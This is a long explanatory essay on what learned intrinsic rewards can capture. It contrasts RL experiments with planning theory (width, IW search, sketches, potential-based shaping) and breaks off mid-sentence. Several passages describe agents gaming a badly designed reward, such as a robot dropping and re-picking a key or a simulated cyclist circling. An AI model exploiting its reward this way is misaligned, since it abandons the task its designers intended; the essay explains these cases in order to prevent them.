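# Learned intrinsic rewards: what they can capture about subgoals, and why most of the evidence concerns learning speed

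## What an intrinsic reward is, and two answers to what a learned one can capture

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. This reward usually defines the task. An intrinsic reward is an additional signal that helps the program learn but does not define the task. People design most intrinsic rewards, but a computer can also learn one from experience. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) answers its title question with experiments. Bonet and Geffner (2023) give a different answer in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*. They work in automated planning, the study of programs that find sequences of actions from a description of a problem. In their view, a learned intrinsic reward should capture the intermediate goals shared by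 a whole family of problems.

### Agents, rewards and exploration

A robot is on a grid of cells, with a locked door in one wall and a key somewhere on the floor. The robot can move one cell at a time, pick up or drop the key, and open the door if it is next to the door and holding the key. The learning program that controls the robot is the agent. The state is everything that affects what can happen next: where the robot and the key are, whether the robot is holding the key, and whether the door is open. At each step the agent chooses an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the door opens or time runs out.

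The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot gets a reward of 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. If it opens the door at step 20, its return is about 0.83. If it opens the door at step 40, its return is about 0.68. Learning changes the policy to increase the expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts its weights.

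The robot's reward is sparse, meaning that almost every step earns nothing. A new agent acts more or less at random, and until it happens to pick up the key and carry it to the door, all its episodes look equally bad. It has to explore, trying actions whose results it does not know yet, and the reward gives it no hint about which ones to try. Geffner (2021), in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, used a similar toy world called Minigrid, a set of grid tasks in which an instruction might be to go to a grey key and open a door. Learning methods at the time needed millions of trials on these tasks and still sometimes failed.

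### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The reward of 1 for the open door is the extrinsic reward, which defines the task and is how the designer judges the agent. Any reward the designer adds to help the agent learn is intrinsic. The name comes from psychology. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to Harlow's observation in 1950 that monkeys will work at puzzles without outside incentive, and date its arrival in reinforcement learning to 2004. Designers often train the agent on a weighted sum of the two rewards. Zheng and colleagues instead train it on the intrinsic reward alone and use the extrinsic reward to measure how good the intrinsic one is.

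Many authors, though not all, think of intrinsic reward as independent of any particular task. The typical example is the exploration bonus, a hand-designed reward for reaching novel, surprising or informative states. Some bonuses count visits and give more reward for states the agent has seldom seen, while others reward reaching states that the agent predicted badly. Either kind would make the robot explore the room and eventually find the key, but the robot would earn the same bonus for inspecting an empty corner. Zheng and colleagues object that such bonuses often fit the task poorly and don't account for how the agent learns.

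A designer can instead write an intrinsic reward for the task at hand, such as 0.1 each time the robot picks up the key. This is risky because the robot can keep dropping the key and picking it up again. If it picks up the key every second step in a long enough episode, its return is about 5, counted from the first pick-up. Opening the door is worth at most 1, so an agent that learned well from this reward would never open it.

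A learned intrinsic reward comes from an outer process that adjusts the reward function. An agent learns from the current reward function, and the outer process measures how much extrinsic reward the agent earns. It then changes the reward function so that agents that learn from it earn more. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore puts learned intrinsic rewards in a "bi-level and meta-optimised" class, separate from novelty bonuses. Research on sparse rewards continues to use both learned rewards and novelty bonuses. The method in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) takes one or more intrinsic reward functions as given and trains a separate exploratory policy on each. It then uses the extrinsic reward that those policies find to improve a main policy. Its success depends on being given suitable intrinsic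 rewards, so it matters in practice what a suitable one contains.

### Why pay for a subgoal

A subgoal is a situation worth reaching on the way to the final goal. For the robot, the obvious one is holding the key. Rough arithmetic shows why a reward for reaching it might help. Suppose the door takes 20 steps, each step offers four choices, and only one sequence works. There are 4²⁰ sequences, about a trillion. If the agent also gets a reward at step 10, when it should have the key, it faces two searches of 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million each. These numbers are exaggerated, since real agents do not enumerate sequences and usually many sequences work. But blind search still grows very quickly as the next reward moves further off, and a reward for a subgoal brings it closer.

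Some subgoals are useful in more problems than others. "Hold a key that fits a closed lock" is a good subgoal in every grid of this type, whatever its size, while "stand on the third cell of the fourth row" is useful only in grids where the key lies there. In planning, a domain is a family of problems that share the same kinds of objects, relations and actions. A domain's subgoal structure is a way of splitting every problem in it into intermediate goals.

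Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2021), in *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains*, wrote such a structure by hand for Grid, a standard planning benchmark in which a robot must bring keys to target cells that may lie behind locks. The structure has four rules. While any locks are closed, the robot should pick up a key that fits one of them, and opening any lock counts as progress. Once every lock is open, the robot should pick up a misplaced key, and then put it where it belongs. The rules don't refer to coordinates or the number of keys, so they apply to Grid problems of any size.

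### The question and the two answers

A reinforcement-learning agent can keep what it has learned in several places, most obviously in its policy. Zheng and colleagues asked whether the reward function could be another. They distinguished knowledge of how to behave, which a policy holds, from knowledge of what to strive for, which a reward holds. This distinction matters if the agent's controls change. Suppose an engineer swaps the robot's left and right commands. A policy that sent the robot left towards the key now sends it the wrong way, but a reward for holding the key is still correct, and a new agent can learn the new controls from it.

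Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in a reward changes behaviour only after the agent has learned from it, while knowledge in a policy affects behaviour immediately. They say they are not trying to show that rewards are the better place to store knowledge.

Their set-up keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart. Each agent starts with a random policy and trains for one "lifetime", which may run to hundreds of episodes. A new random agent then replaces it, and only the reward function carries over. A reward function's score is the lifetime return, which is the extrinsic reward the agent collects over all its episodes. They concluded from experiments in small gridworlds that a learned reward can capture when to explore and when to stop, that a key must come before a box, and that the task is about to change. They also found that it can work for agents with different actions or a different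 learning algorithm.

In planning research, Drexler and colleagues in 2021 offered their hand-written rules, called sketches, as a "convenient high-level alternative" to the intrinsic rewards that others hoped to learn with neural networks. Later that year Geffner treated subgoals and intrinsic rewards as near synonyms. He complained that researchers tried out network designs and compared their performance without first saying what the network was supposed to learn. He wanted a mathematical description of what should be learned, independent of the method that computes it. *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning* (2022) also interprets recent reinforcement learning as expressing useful subgoals through intrinsic rewards.

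Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2022) first replied directly to Zheng and colleagues in *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width*. They wrote that the question in Zheng and colleagues' title has a "clean and simple" answer, which is that intrinsic rewards are supposed to capture common subgoal structure. In their view, Zheng and colleagues gave a less crisp answer, that learned intrinsic rewards should speed up learning, because they had no language for families of problems or for subgoals.

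Bonet and Geffner repeated the passage with two changes. They narrowed the answer, saying that rewards should capture the "general, low-width subgoal structure of the domain". Low width means roughly that a search can reach each subgoal while keeping track of only a few facts at a time. They also extended the complaint to the reinforcement-learning literature as a whole, whose answer they called "purely experimental", with learned intrinsic rewards "just supposed to speed up the convergence" of learning.

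This assessment is partly fair. Zheng and colleagues do rest their answer on experiments, which they describe as proofs of concept, and they offer no theory of what a good reward must contain. The part about speed is less fair, because they also plotted what the learned reward functions rewarded and tested them on other kinds of agents, and neither is a measurement of speed. The emphasis on speed does fit their objective, however. Lifetime return counts early episodes as well as late ones, so a reward function scores well if agents learn quickly from it, for whatever reason.

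The planning answer also has gaps. It gets only a few sentences of related work in both papers, and neither paper trains a reward function. Its underlying theory covers only deterministic problems in which the planner knows the starting situation and the goal. In several of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, a new agent does not know which object is worth most, and a good reward has to lead the agent to find out. Low-width subgoal structure, as Bonet and Geffner define it, does not describe that kind of knowledge.

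More recently, Aichmüller and Geffner (2024) took a more modest tone in *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They list intrinsic rewards as one of several forms that problem structure takes in reinforcement learning, and write that the principles behind such decompositions "are not well understood". As a result, they say, methods for learning subgoals work in some domains and fail completely in others, for reasons no one can clearly explain. They also use deep reinforcement learning to learn subgoals, so the two camps now differ less in method than the complaint suggests.

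### Can, should and do

"What can learned intrinsic rewards capture?" is about what is possible. The planning reply is about what rewards should capture, and the complaint is about what experiments have shown. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

A reward *can* represent subgoal structure if some reward function gives reward for the right subgoals in every problem of a domain and still leads the agent to pursue the final goal. The robot that picks up and drops its key shows that rewarding subgoals does not guarantee this pursuit. The natural evidence is mathematical, either a construction of such a function or a proof that none exists. A single convincing experimental example would also be enough to show that one exists. A failed search proves little, because the search may have been too weak.

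Whether a reward *should* represent subgoal structure depends on what it is for. Bonet and Geffner want every problem in a domain to be solvable by searches that need little computation. The relevant evidence for that purpose is theorems about how much computation search needs, and planning experiments that test whether subgoals learned on small problems still work on large ones. Zheng and colleagues want a particular kind of agent to earn as much extrinsic reward as possible over its lifetime. The best reward for that purpose could be different, and in worlds small enough to test very many reward functions, researchers can examine what the best one rewards. If it rewards something other than subgoals, the planning answer is wrong for that agent, even if the theory of search is sound.

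The usual evidence that trained reward functions actually represent subgoals is weak. Most papers report a learning curve, a plot of task performance against the amount of training. Suppose that agents open the door sooner with a learned reward than without it. The function may reward holding the key, visiting new cells (as an exploration bonus does), or following a path that happens to be right for one particular grid. In a fixed grid, all three could produce much the same curve. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine the reward in each state, or move the key and enlarge the grid. After those changes, the path leads to an empty cell, the exploration bonus sends the robot over a larger floor with no preference for the key, and only the reward for holding the key still encourages the robot to get it.

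## Theory from planning: subgoals and the width of a problem

Bonet and Geffner hold that a learned intrinsic reward should capture subgoals of low width. Width measures how hard a goal is for a particular search algorithm. The language for writing down subgoals came later, as a way to split problems into parts that the algorithm can solve.

### States as sets of facts

In classical planning, the outcome of every action is certain and the planner knows the starting situation. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set is false. In the room with the key and the door, a state might include the facts "the robot is in cell 7", "the robot is holding the key" and "the door is open".

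Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, the robot can pick up the key if they are in the same cell and the robot's hand is empty. Picking it up adds the fact that the robot is holding the key, and removes the facts that the key is in that cell and that the hand is empty. A planning problem consists of objects, actions, an initial state and a set of goal facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that makes all the goal facts true, and an optimal plan has the fewest actions. The planner has a description of every action, so it can work out the results of a plan without moving the robot.

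A problem with N possible facts has up to 2^N states, which for N = 100 is about 10³⁰. Many of these states are impossible (for example, the robot can't be in two cells at once), but the number of possible states usually still grows exponentially with the number of objects. Breadth-first search checks every state one action from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. Given enough time and memory, it always finds a shortest plan if one exists, but large problems require too much of both.

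### Novelty and the search IW(k)

*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) describes a breadth-first search that discards most states, using a measure of novelty. A new state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of facts that are all true in it but were never all true together in an earlier state. A state with novelty 1 contains a fact that was not true in any earlier state. In a state with novelty 2, every fact has appeared before, but some pair of facts has not appeared together. The search, called IW(k) for iterated width, discards every state whose novelty is greater than k.

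A corridor of four cells illustrates this. The robot starts in cell 2 with an empty hand, and a package lies in cell 1. There are ten facts: four positions for the robot, four for the package, "holding the package" and "hand empty". They combine into 20 possible states.

Suppose the goal is to hold the package. After one action the robot can be in cell 1 or cell 3. Both positions are new facts, so IW(1) keeps both states. From cell 1 the robot can pick up the package. Holding the package is also a new fact, so IW(1) keeps that state too, and it has found the optimal plan, which is to move left and then pick up the package.

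Now suppose the package has to end up in cell 4, so the search continues. It keeps the state in which the robot has walked to cell 4 without the package, since that position is new. It then generates the state in which the robot has carried the package from cell 1 to cell 2. The robot was in cell 2 at the start, and it was already holding the package one step earlier, so neither fact is new and IW(1) discards the state. But every plan that delivers the package passes through that state. All the other successors repeat earlier states, so the search stops with five states kept and no plan. IW(2) keeps the discarded state, because "robot in cell 2" and "holding the package" had never been true together, and it finds a plan.

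### What width measures

The width of a problem is a value of k that is sure to be large enough. To define it, take a chain of groups of facts t₀, t₁, …, tₙ, each with at most k facts, that meets three conditions:

- t₀ is true in the initial state.
- Any optimal plan for reaching tᵢ becomes an optimal plan for reaching tᵢ₊₁ after one more action.
- Any optimal plan for reaching tₙ is an optimal plan for the whole problem.

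The width is the smallest k for which such a chain exists. Song, Umboh and colleagues, in *Computing Planning Width* (2026), compare the groups to stepping stones, where the width is the size of the biggest stone the planner needs. By convention, a problem that takes at most one action has width 0, and an unsolvable problem has infinite width.

In the corridor, holding the package has width 1, through the chain "robot in cell 2", "robot in cell 1", "holding the package". Delivering it to cell 4 has width 2, because the middle of the chain needs pairs such as "robot in cell 2 and holding the package". Single facts are not enough, because the robot reaches that state after three actions but was in cell 2 at the start and held the package after two. The state is therefore not the quickest way to make either fact true. Bonet and Geffner prove the general result: if every optimal plan passes through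 a state that is not a quickest way to reach any group of k facts, the width is greater than k.

The second condition makes IW(k) safe because it applies to any optimal plan, not just one. The search keeps the first state it finds that contains a new group of facts and may discard later states that contain the same group, without being able to determine which of them leads to the goal. If every optimal plan for one stepping stone can continue to the next, it doesn't matter which state the search kept.

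Song and colleagues give an example in which a chain fails this condition. Block A stands on B, which stands on C, and the goal is to put C on A. The chain fails if its last stepping stone before the goal is "holding C", because one of the shortest ways to get hold of C is to put A on the table, put B on A, and then pick up C. No single action can then put C on A. The last stepping stone has to be the pair "holding C and nothing on A".

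Bonet and Geffner use a slightly looser definition, with a set of groups instead of a single chain, so that the next stone can depend on which state the search has reached. This can lower the width but never raise it. If the width is unknown, a planner can run IW(0), IW(1), IW(2) and so on until one of them finds a plan. This procedure, called IW, may stop early with a plan longer than necessary.

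### What the search costs

IW(k) keeps a state only if it is the first to contain some group of at most k facts. There are at most about Nᵏ such groups, so the search expands at most about Nᵏ states, where expanding a state means generating every state one action away. If each state allows at most b actions, the search generates at most about bNᵏ states and checks each one for novelty. An action changes only a few facts, so each check covers only the groups that include a changed fact, and there are on the order of Nᵏ⁻¹ of these. Multiplying the number of states by the number of groups per check gives a running time of order bN²ᵏ⁻¹.

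With N = 100, IW(1) expands at most 100 states and takes time of order 100b. IW(2) expands at most 10,000 states and takes time of order 1,000,000b. For a robot with four actions, these times are about 400 and 4 million elementary steps. IW(3) takes time of order 10¹⁰b, so in practice "low" width means 1 or 2. For any fixed k, the time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

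*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) contrasts this with a breadth-first search that stops at a certain depth, which has no comparable guarantee of reaching a solution. Even so, IW(2) takes more computation than IW(1), and the difference matters in practice. The paper's method uses a coarser notion of novelty, which saves time but loses the guarantee.

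### Blocksworld, and why so many widths are small

Blocksworld is a standard test domain in which a gripper moves blocks one at a time between towers and a table. Three kinds of goal in this domain have very different widths.

Clearing a given block x has width 1, however many blocks there are. The chain follows the blocks above x from the top down: holding the first, first on the table, holding the second, second on the table, and so on. Each step in the chain can be a single fact because the gripper can't pick up the second block until it has picked up the first and put it down.

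Placing block x on block y has width 2 in general. If x and y are in different towers and both have blocks above them, both must be cleared before x can be placed on y. The quickest way to clear x leaves the blocks on y in place, and vice versa, so no single fact identifies the state in which both are clear.

Arbitrary goals, which may specify the position of every block, have unbounded width. If some k were large enough for all of them, IW(k) would find optimal plans for every Blocksworld problem in polynomial time. This task is NP-hard, so that would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Finding a plan that need not be optimal is easy, since one can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up.

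Lipovetzky and Geffner checked how common small widths are. They split problems from 37 benchmark domains into 37,921 problems, each with a single goal fact. For each, they recorded the smallest k for which IW(k) found a plan, which is never greater than the true width. Averaged over the domains, k = 1 was enough for 37.0% of problems, k = 2 for a further 51.3%, and 11.7% needed more. Averaging over domains keeps one very easy domain, Visitall, from dominating the result, since it supplies 21,859 of the problems. With two hours and 2 GB of memory for each problem, IW solved 34,627 problems and ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762. There were clear exceptions, such as Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, where 91% of the single-fact goals needed k greater than 2.

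Bonet and Geffner (2020), in *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width*, asked whether so many unrelated domains have small widths because of the domains themselves or because of how people happened to write them down. Their answer involves both, and starts from general policies, which are rules for acting that solve every problem in a domain.

General policies use features. A feature is a function that has a value in every state of every problem in the domain, either true or false or a whole number. For clearing block x, two features are enough: H, which is true if the gripper is holding a block, and n, the number of blocks above x. The policy has two rules:

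- {¬H, n > 0} ↦ {H, n↓}: if the gripper is empty and there are blocks above x, pick up one of them.
- {H} ↦ {¬H}: if the gripper is holding a block, put it down somewhere other than above x.

The left side of a rule is a condition and the right side is a change. The symbol ¬ means "not", ↓ means a number goes down, and a question mark after a feature means the feature may change in any way. Features that the right side leaves out must keep their values, so the second rule forbids putting the block back above x. The rules describe changes instead of naming actions, because "pick up block 7" makes no sense in a problem with five blocks.

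Bonet and Geffner then prove a link between policies and width. Suppose a class of problems has an optimal general policy and, in each problem, groups of at most k facts identify the states along some of the policy's paths to the goal. Then the class has width at most k, and IW(k) follows one of those paths without access to the policy. In the clearing problem, "holding block 3" and "block 3 on the table" mark exactly the stages of the policy. This explains the small widths, but not why such policies are common.

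The width of a domain depends on how people happen to write it down, because the facts that width relies on have to be in the description. Bonet and Geffner consider a robot that carries packages from one room to another, one by one. If each package has a name, the width grows with the number of packages. If the packages are interchangeable and there is one fact for each possible count, the width is 2. If the count is in binary, the width becomes unbounded again. A claim that a domain has low width therefore applies only to a particular list of facts.

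### From single goals to sketches

Most real problems have several goal facts, and Aichmüller and Geffner note that such problems often have no bounded width. The obvious remedy is to achieve the goals one at a time. Lipovetzky and Geffner's SIW algorithm does this by running IW until one more goal fact is true, then repeating from the state it has reached. SIW solved all 50 of their full Blocksworld problems but none of the 20 full problems in a domain called Floortile, even though 96% of the single goals in Floortile had effective width 1. A problem can be hard even when each of its goals is easy, if achieving one goal in the wrong way blocks another.

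A better decomposition needs subgoals that are not just pieces of the final goal, such as picking up a key that appears in no goal fact. Bonet and Geffner define a serialization as a relation between states that holds between s and s′ if s′ counts as a subgoal from s. The state s′ may be many actions away from s. The relation must have no cycles, so a planner that moves from subgoal to subgoal can never return to where it was. For each state s, the serialization defines the subproblem of getting from s to either the final goal or a subgoal from s. The width of the serialization is the greatest width among the subproblems that the planner can encounter.

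A sketch is a serialization written as a set of rules. The rules have the same form as policy rules, but the change on the right side may take any number of actions. For example, {¬H} ↦ {H} means "pick something up now" in a policy, but "get to a state in which you are holding something" in a sketch.

### The Delivery domain worked through

In the Delivery domain, a robot has to bring packages scattered over a grid to one target cell, carrying one at a time. Let u be the number of undelivered packages, and let H be true if the robot is holding a package.

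Without a sketch, a problem with one package has width 2, as in the corridor. With more packages the width grows, because the search has to keep track of which ones it has already delivered. Suppose there are five packages and the robot has just delivered the fourth. A group of three facts can record the positions of at most three of the delivered packages, so it doesn't distinguish this state from states reachable in fewer steps, where one of those four has not been delivered. Bonet and Geffner use this argument to prove that problems with k + 2 packages have width greater than k.

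Adding a single rule, {u > 0} ↦ {u↓, H?}, makes any state with fewer undelivered packages a subgoal. Each subproblem is then to deliver one more package, wherever the others are. The search for the next delivery starts with the earlier packages already at the target, so it doesn't have to keep track of them. The sketch has width 2 for any number of packages.

A second rule, {¬H} ↦ {H}, also makes picking up a package a subgoal. The rule doesn't mention u, so u has to stay the same. This prevents the robot from picking up a package it has already delivered, because that would raise u. Each delivery now splits into two searches. To pick up a package, the search only has to track the robot's position until "holding the package" becomes true. To deliver it, the search again tracks only the robot's position, since the robot is already holding the package. Single facts are enough for both searches,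 so the sketch has width 1.

Bonet and Geffner compare several sets of rules for this domain:

| Rules in the sketch | Width with one package | Width with any number of packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | unbounded |
| Pick up a package | 1 | unbounded |
| Decrease u | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up a package; decrease u | 1 | 1 |
| The same two, plus "move closer to the nearest package" and "move closer to the target" | 0 | 0 |

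The second row shows that picking up a package does not help on its own in problems with many packages, even though it seems an obvious subgoal. After the first pick-up, the robot still faces all the remaining deliveries as one problem.

SIW_R, the algorithm that uses a sketch R, runs an IW search from the current state until it finds either the final goal or a state that some rule of the sketch allows as a subgoal. It moves to that state, discards all information from the search, and starts a new search. It is greedy, meaning that it never backtracks to try a different subgoal. In the corridor, the first search ends when the robot picks up the package in cell 1. In the second search, the robot carries the package to cell 2. IW(1) discarded this state before, but now keeps it because the robot has not been in cell 2 since the new search began. The search continues to cell 4, where the robot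 drops the package.

A sketch can greatly reduce the search. On a 10 by 10 grid with five packages, there are 606 possible facts and about a trillion states. With the two-rule sketch, SIW_R needs ten searches, each expanding at most 606 states. With only "decrease u", it needs five searches, each expanding at most about 367,000 states. With no sketch, the width can be 4 or more, and the bound for IW(4) is over 100 billion states. However, SIW_R's whole plan may not be optimal, because it picks up the nearest package first, which can make the tour longer than necessary.

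Delivery is simple enough that a good sketch is easy to guess. But Drexler and colleagues showed in 2021 that hand-written sketches also give low polynomial running times in many domains that plain SIW cannot solve. Programs can learn sketches from small example problems.

### Policies as sketches of width zero

The last row of the table has width 0, which means that each subgoal is one action away, so no search is needed and the sketch is a policy. Bonet and Geffner prove that, in general, a set of rules is a policy that solves a domain if and only if it is a sketch of width 0 for that domain.

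This puts policies and subgoals on a single scale. An empty sketch leaves all the work to the search, while a policy needs no search but requires more rules and features, in this case the distances to the nearest package and to the target. Sketches of width 1 or 2 lie in between. They contain enough knowledge to keep each search fast and omit the details that a fast search can recover. Zheng and colleagues distinguished knowing what to strive for from knowing how to behave. In planning, the two differ in how far away the next required change may be.

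### Termination, and the Towers of Hanoi

Low width limits the computation each search needs, but it doesn't limit the number of searches. A bad set of rules could even make the planner repeat the same subgoals forever. For example, given the rules "if you are not holding a package, pick one up" and "if you are holding a package, put it down", the planner achieves each subgoal easily but never finishes. These rules don't count as a sketch, because the relation they define has cycles. The robot that earned reward by dropping its key and picking it up again was caught in the same kind of loop.

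A procedure called Sieve can rule out cycles by examining only the rules. It draws a graph with one node for each combination of basic conditions, such as "H true, u above zero", and an arrow wherever a rule allows a change from one combination to another. It then looks for a set of nodes that can all reach one another, and for a number that some arrow in the set decreases and none increases. Since the number can't go below zero, the planner can follow the decreasing arrows only finitely many times, so Sieve deletes them. It repeats this until no loops remain, then accepts the rules. If loops remain but it can delete nothing more, it rejects the rules.

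For the two-rule Delivery sketch, no rule increases u, so Sieve deletes every arrow that decreases it. Only the arrows from "not holding" to "holding" remain, and they don't form a loop, so Sieve accepts the sketch. For the rules "pick up" and "put down", there is no number to decrease, and Sieve rejects them. The test doesn't use any information about grids or packages, but its running time is exponential in the number of features.

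A sketch that passes is called terminating. It never visits the same combination of feature values twice, which limits the number of subproblems. If the sketch has m numerical features and each takes at most about N values, there are on the order of Nᵐ combinations, and so at most that many searches.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows what can happen without this limit. A player moves a tower of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With an odd number of disks, a simple strategy works. On every other move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg to the left, or from the first peg to the third. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Bonet and Geffner write this strategy as a policy with four true-or-false features. Because the policy solves the puzzle, it is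 a sketch of width zero, in which every subproblem takes a single action.

But a tower of d disks takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and over two million for 21, and SIW_R runs one trivial search per move. The policy necessarily fails the Sieve test because its four features have only 16 combinations, so any plan with more than 15 moves visits some combination twice. Subgoals can therefore be as easy as possible and correct for every problem size, yet still not give a fast solution.

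### What "general, low-width subgoal structure" means

Bonet and Geffner don't define this phrase as a technical term, but their paper defines each of its parts. "General" means that one set of rules applies to every problem in the domain, because the rules use features that have a value in all of them. "Subgoal structure" is the relation between states that the rules define. "Low-width" means that every subproblem a planner can meet while following the rules has width at most k, a small constant that doesn't grow with the problem. This limit also excludes rules that lead to dead ends, since an unsolvable subproblem has infinite width.

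If the sketch is also terminating, the whole domain is solvable in polynomial time. Solving a problem takes at most on the order of Nᵐ searches. Each search takes time of order bN²ᵏ⁻¹, plus about Nᵏ⁺¹ to compute the features in the states it expands. For the two-rule Delivery sketch, m = 1 and k = 1, so the total is of order N³ + bN². The sketch fixes m and k for every problem in the domain, so a larger grid or more packages would increase N but not the exponents. Drexler and colleagues gave a similar bound in 2022. The argument requires termination, as Hanoi shows, although the phrase itself doesn't mention it.

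The definition makes planning's account of subgoals precise enough to test, but it allows more than one correct set of subgoals. The Delivery domain has general sketches of width 2, 1 and 0. A reward function that responded only to deliveries would match the width-2 sketch, and one that also responded to pick-ups would match the width-1 sketch. So finding no reward for pick-ups would not show that the learned reward misses the subgoal structure.

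A problem with low width can also be hard for a learning agent. IW has a description of the actions, so it can return to any state it has kept and try something else from there. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to act its way back. For example, suppose an agent starts at one end of a line of 21 positions, where one action moves it forward and the other returns it to the start. Each state consists of a single fact, so reaching the far end has width 1, and IW(1) gets there after expanding 20 states. An agent that chooses at random needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about two million actions on average. Low width guarantees that a subgoal is easy for IW, but the claim that it is easy for an agent that explores in some other way needs separate evidence.

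### Limits of the theory

Width is hard to compute, even for a planner. Song and colleagues proved that deciding whether a problem has width at most k is PSPACE-complete when k is part of the input, which makes it as hard in general as planning. For a fixed k it is coNP-complete, which is still intractable in the worst case.

Width is hard even to approximate. Nguyen (2026), in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan*, constructed problems whose width is either 1 or proportional to the number of facts, and proved that telling the two apart is NP-hard even given the only optimal plan. These are worst cases. For ordinary domains, people can often prove a bound by hand, as with Blocksworld, or test the problem by running IW(k). A failure proves that the width is greater than k, but IW(k) can also succeed when the width is greater than k.

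A problem may also have no subgoals of the desired low width. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* notes that goals of width 2 cannot always be split into subgoals of width 1. In such a domain, some searches would still take more computation than IW(1), even with finer subgoals.

The theory also assumes that the planner can see the state as a list of facts and can compute the features from it. The polynomial bounds hold only if the features are quick to compute and take few values. The exact distance to the final goal would be an ideal feature, but it can take exponential time to compute, so Bonet and Geffner exclude it. An agent that learns from camera images starts with neither facts nor features. *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning* describes ways to learn the facts and action descriptions from a graph of states, but treats learning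 them from Atari screen images as an open challenge. The paper also doesn't cover continuous change or events that the agent doesn't cause.

Finally, the theory requires deterministic actions. Policies seem to extend fairly easily to actions with several possible results, and *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) has since pursued this extension. In that setting, a policy solves a problem if it reaches the goal in every run in which chance is fair. Width is harder to extend, and Bonet and Geffner write that it is not yet clear how to define it for such domains so that problems of bounded width remain solvable in polynomial time and many benchmarks still qualify. Their paper therefore gives no definition of a low-width subgoal that could be used to check a learned reward in a task where a robot's grip sometimes slips.

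## Theory of rewards: what an added reward can change, and whether it can carry subgoals

A sketch is written for a planner, which can test whether a state is a subgoal and, if so, restart its search from there. A reinforcement-learning agent is guided only by numerical rewards. For a learned reward to capture a sketch, there must be a way to convert the sketch into rewards that help the agent learn without changing the task. Bonet and Geffner don't provide one, but the theory of reward shaping supplies most of what is needed.

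### Added rewards that leave the task unchanged

An added reward can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle moving along a line of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back yields 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can collect more reward by repeating this than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which a simulated cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

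The designer can prevent this by charging for moves away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of this remedy, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line, each move forward adds 3 to the reward and each move back subtracts 3. Going forward and back still gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the added reward.

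The general argument is that the added rewards cancel. Over an episode of T steps, their discounted sum is

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of all states between the first and last cancel. If the final state has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from a given state by the same amount, so optimal and near-optimal policies remain so.

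The condition on the final state matters in practice. Suppose γ = 1, holding a key has potential 1, and an episode can end because time runs out. A robot that ends the episode holding the key keeps the extra 1, so it may keep holding the key rather than risk trying the door. The designer can avoid this by setting the potential to 0 whenever an episode ends, for any reason. In undiscounted problems, Klassen also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

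Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, only potential-based additions are sure to preserve the best policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof assumes a "complete" set of possible transitions, and that Porteus had published a related transformation in 1975. In a particular task, many other changes may also preserve the best policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that do.

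A good potential can make learning much easier. If Φ(s) is the highest return the agent can expect from s, the agent can choose the best action by comparing only immediate rewards. Computing that potential amounts to solving the problem, but the designer can try an estimate instead. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which an agent on a grid must collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The potential is −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)t, where n is the number of subgoals already achieved and t is an estimated number of steps. Each flag raises the potential by t/5, so this handwritten potential rewards the agent for achieving subgoals.

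Policy invariance weakens the contrast that Bonet and Geffner draw between capturing subgoal structure and speeding up convergence. If an agent would find a best policy for a single problem anyway, the only benefit it can get from a potential-based subgoal reward, even a perfect one, is faster learning. A reward based on a general sketch would be distinguishable only across problems, because the same function should help in every problem of the domain, including larger ones.

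### Agents that cannot find the best policy

The invariance result is about preserving the best policy, which is of little use to the many agents that never find that policy. They may plan only a few steps ahead, fail to tell different situations apart, or use a learning algorithm that stops before reaching it.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that designers should therefore treat the reward as one more setting of the agent, like its learning rate. The designer looks for the reward function R that maximizes

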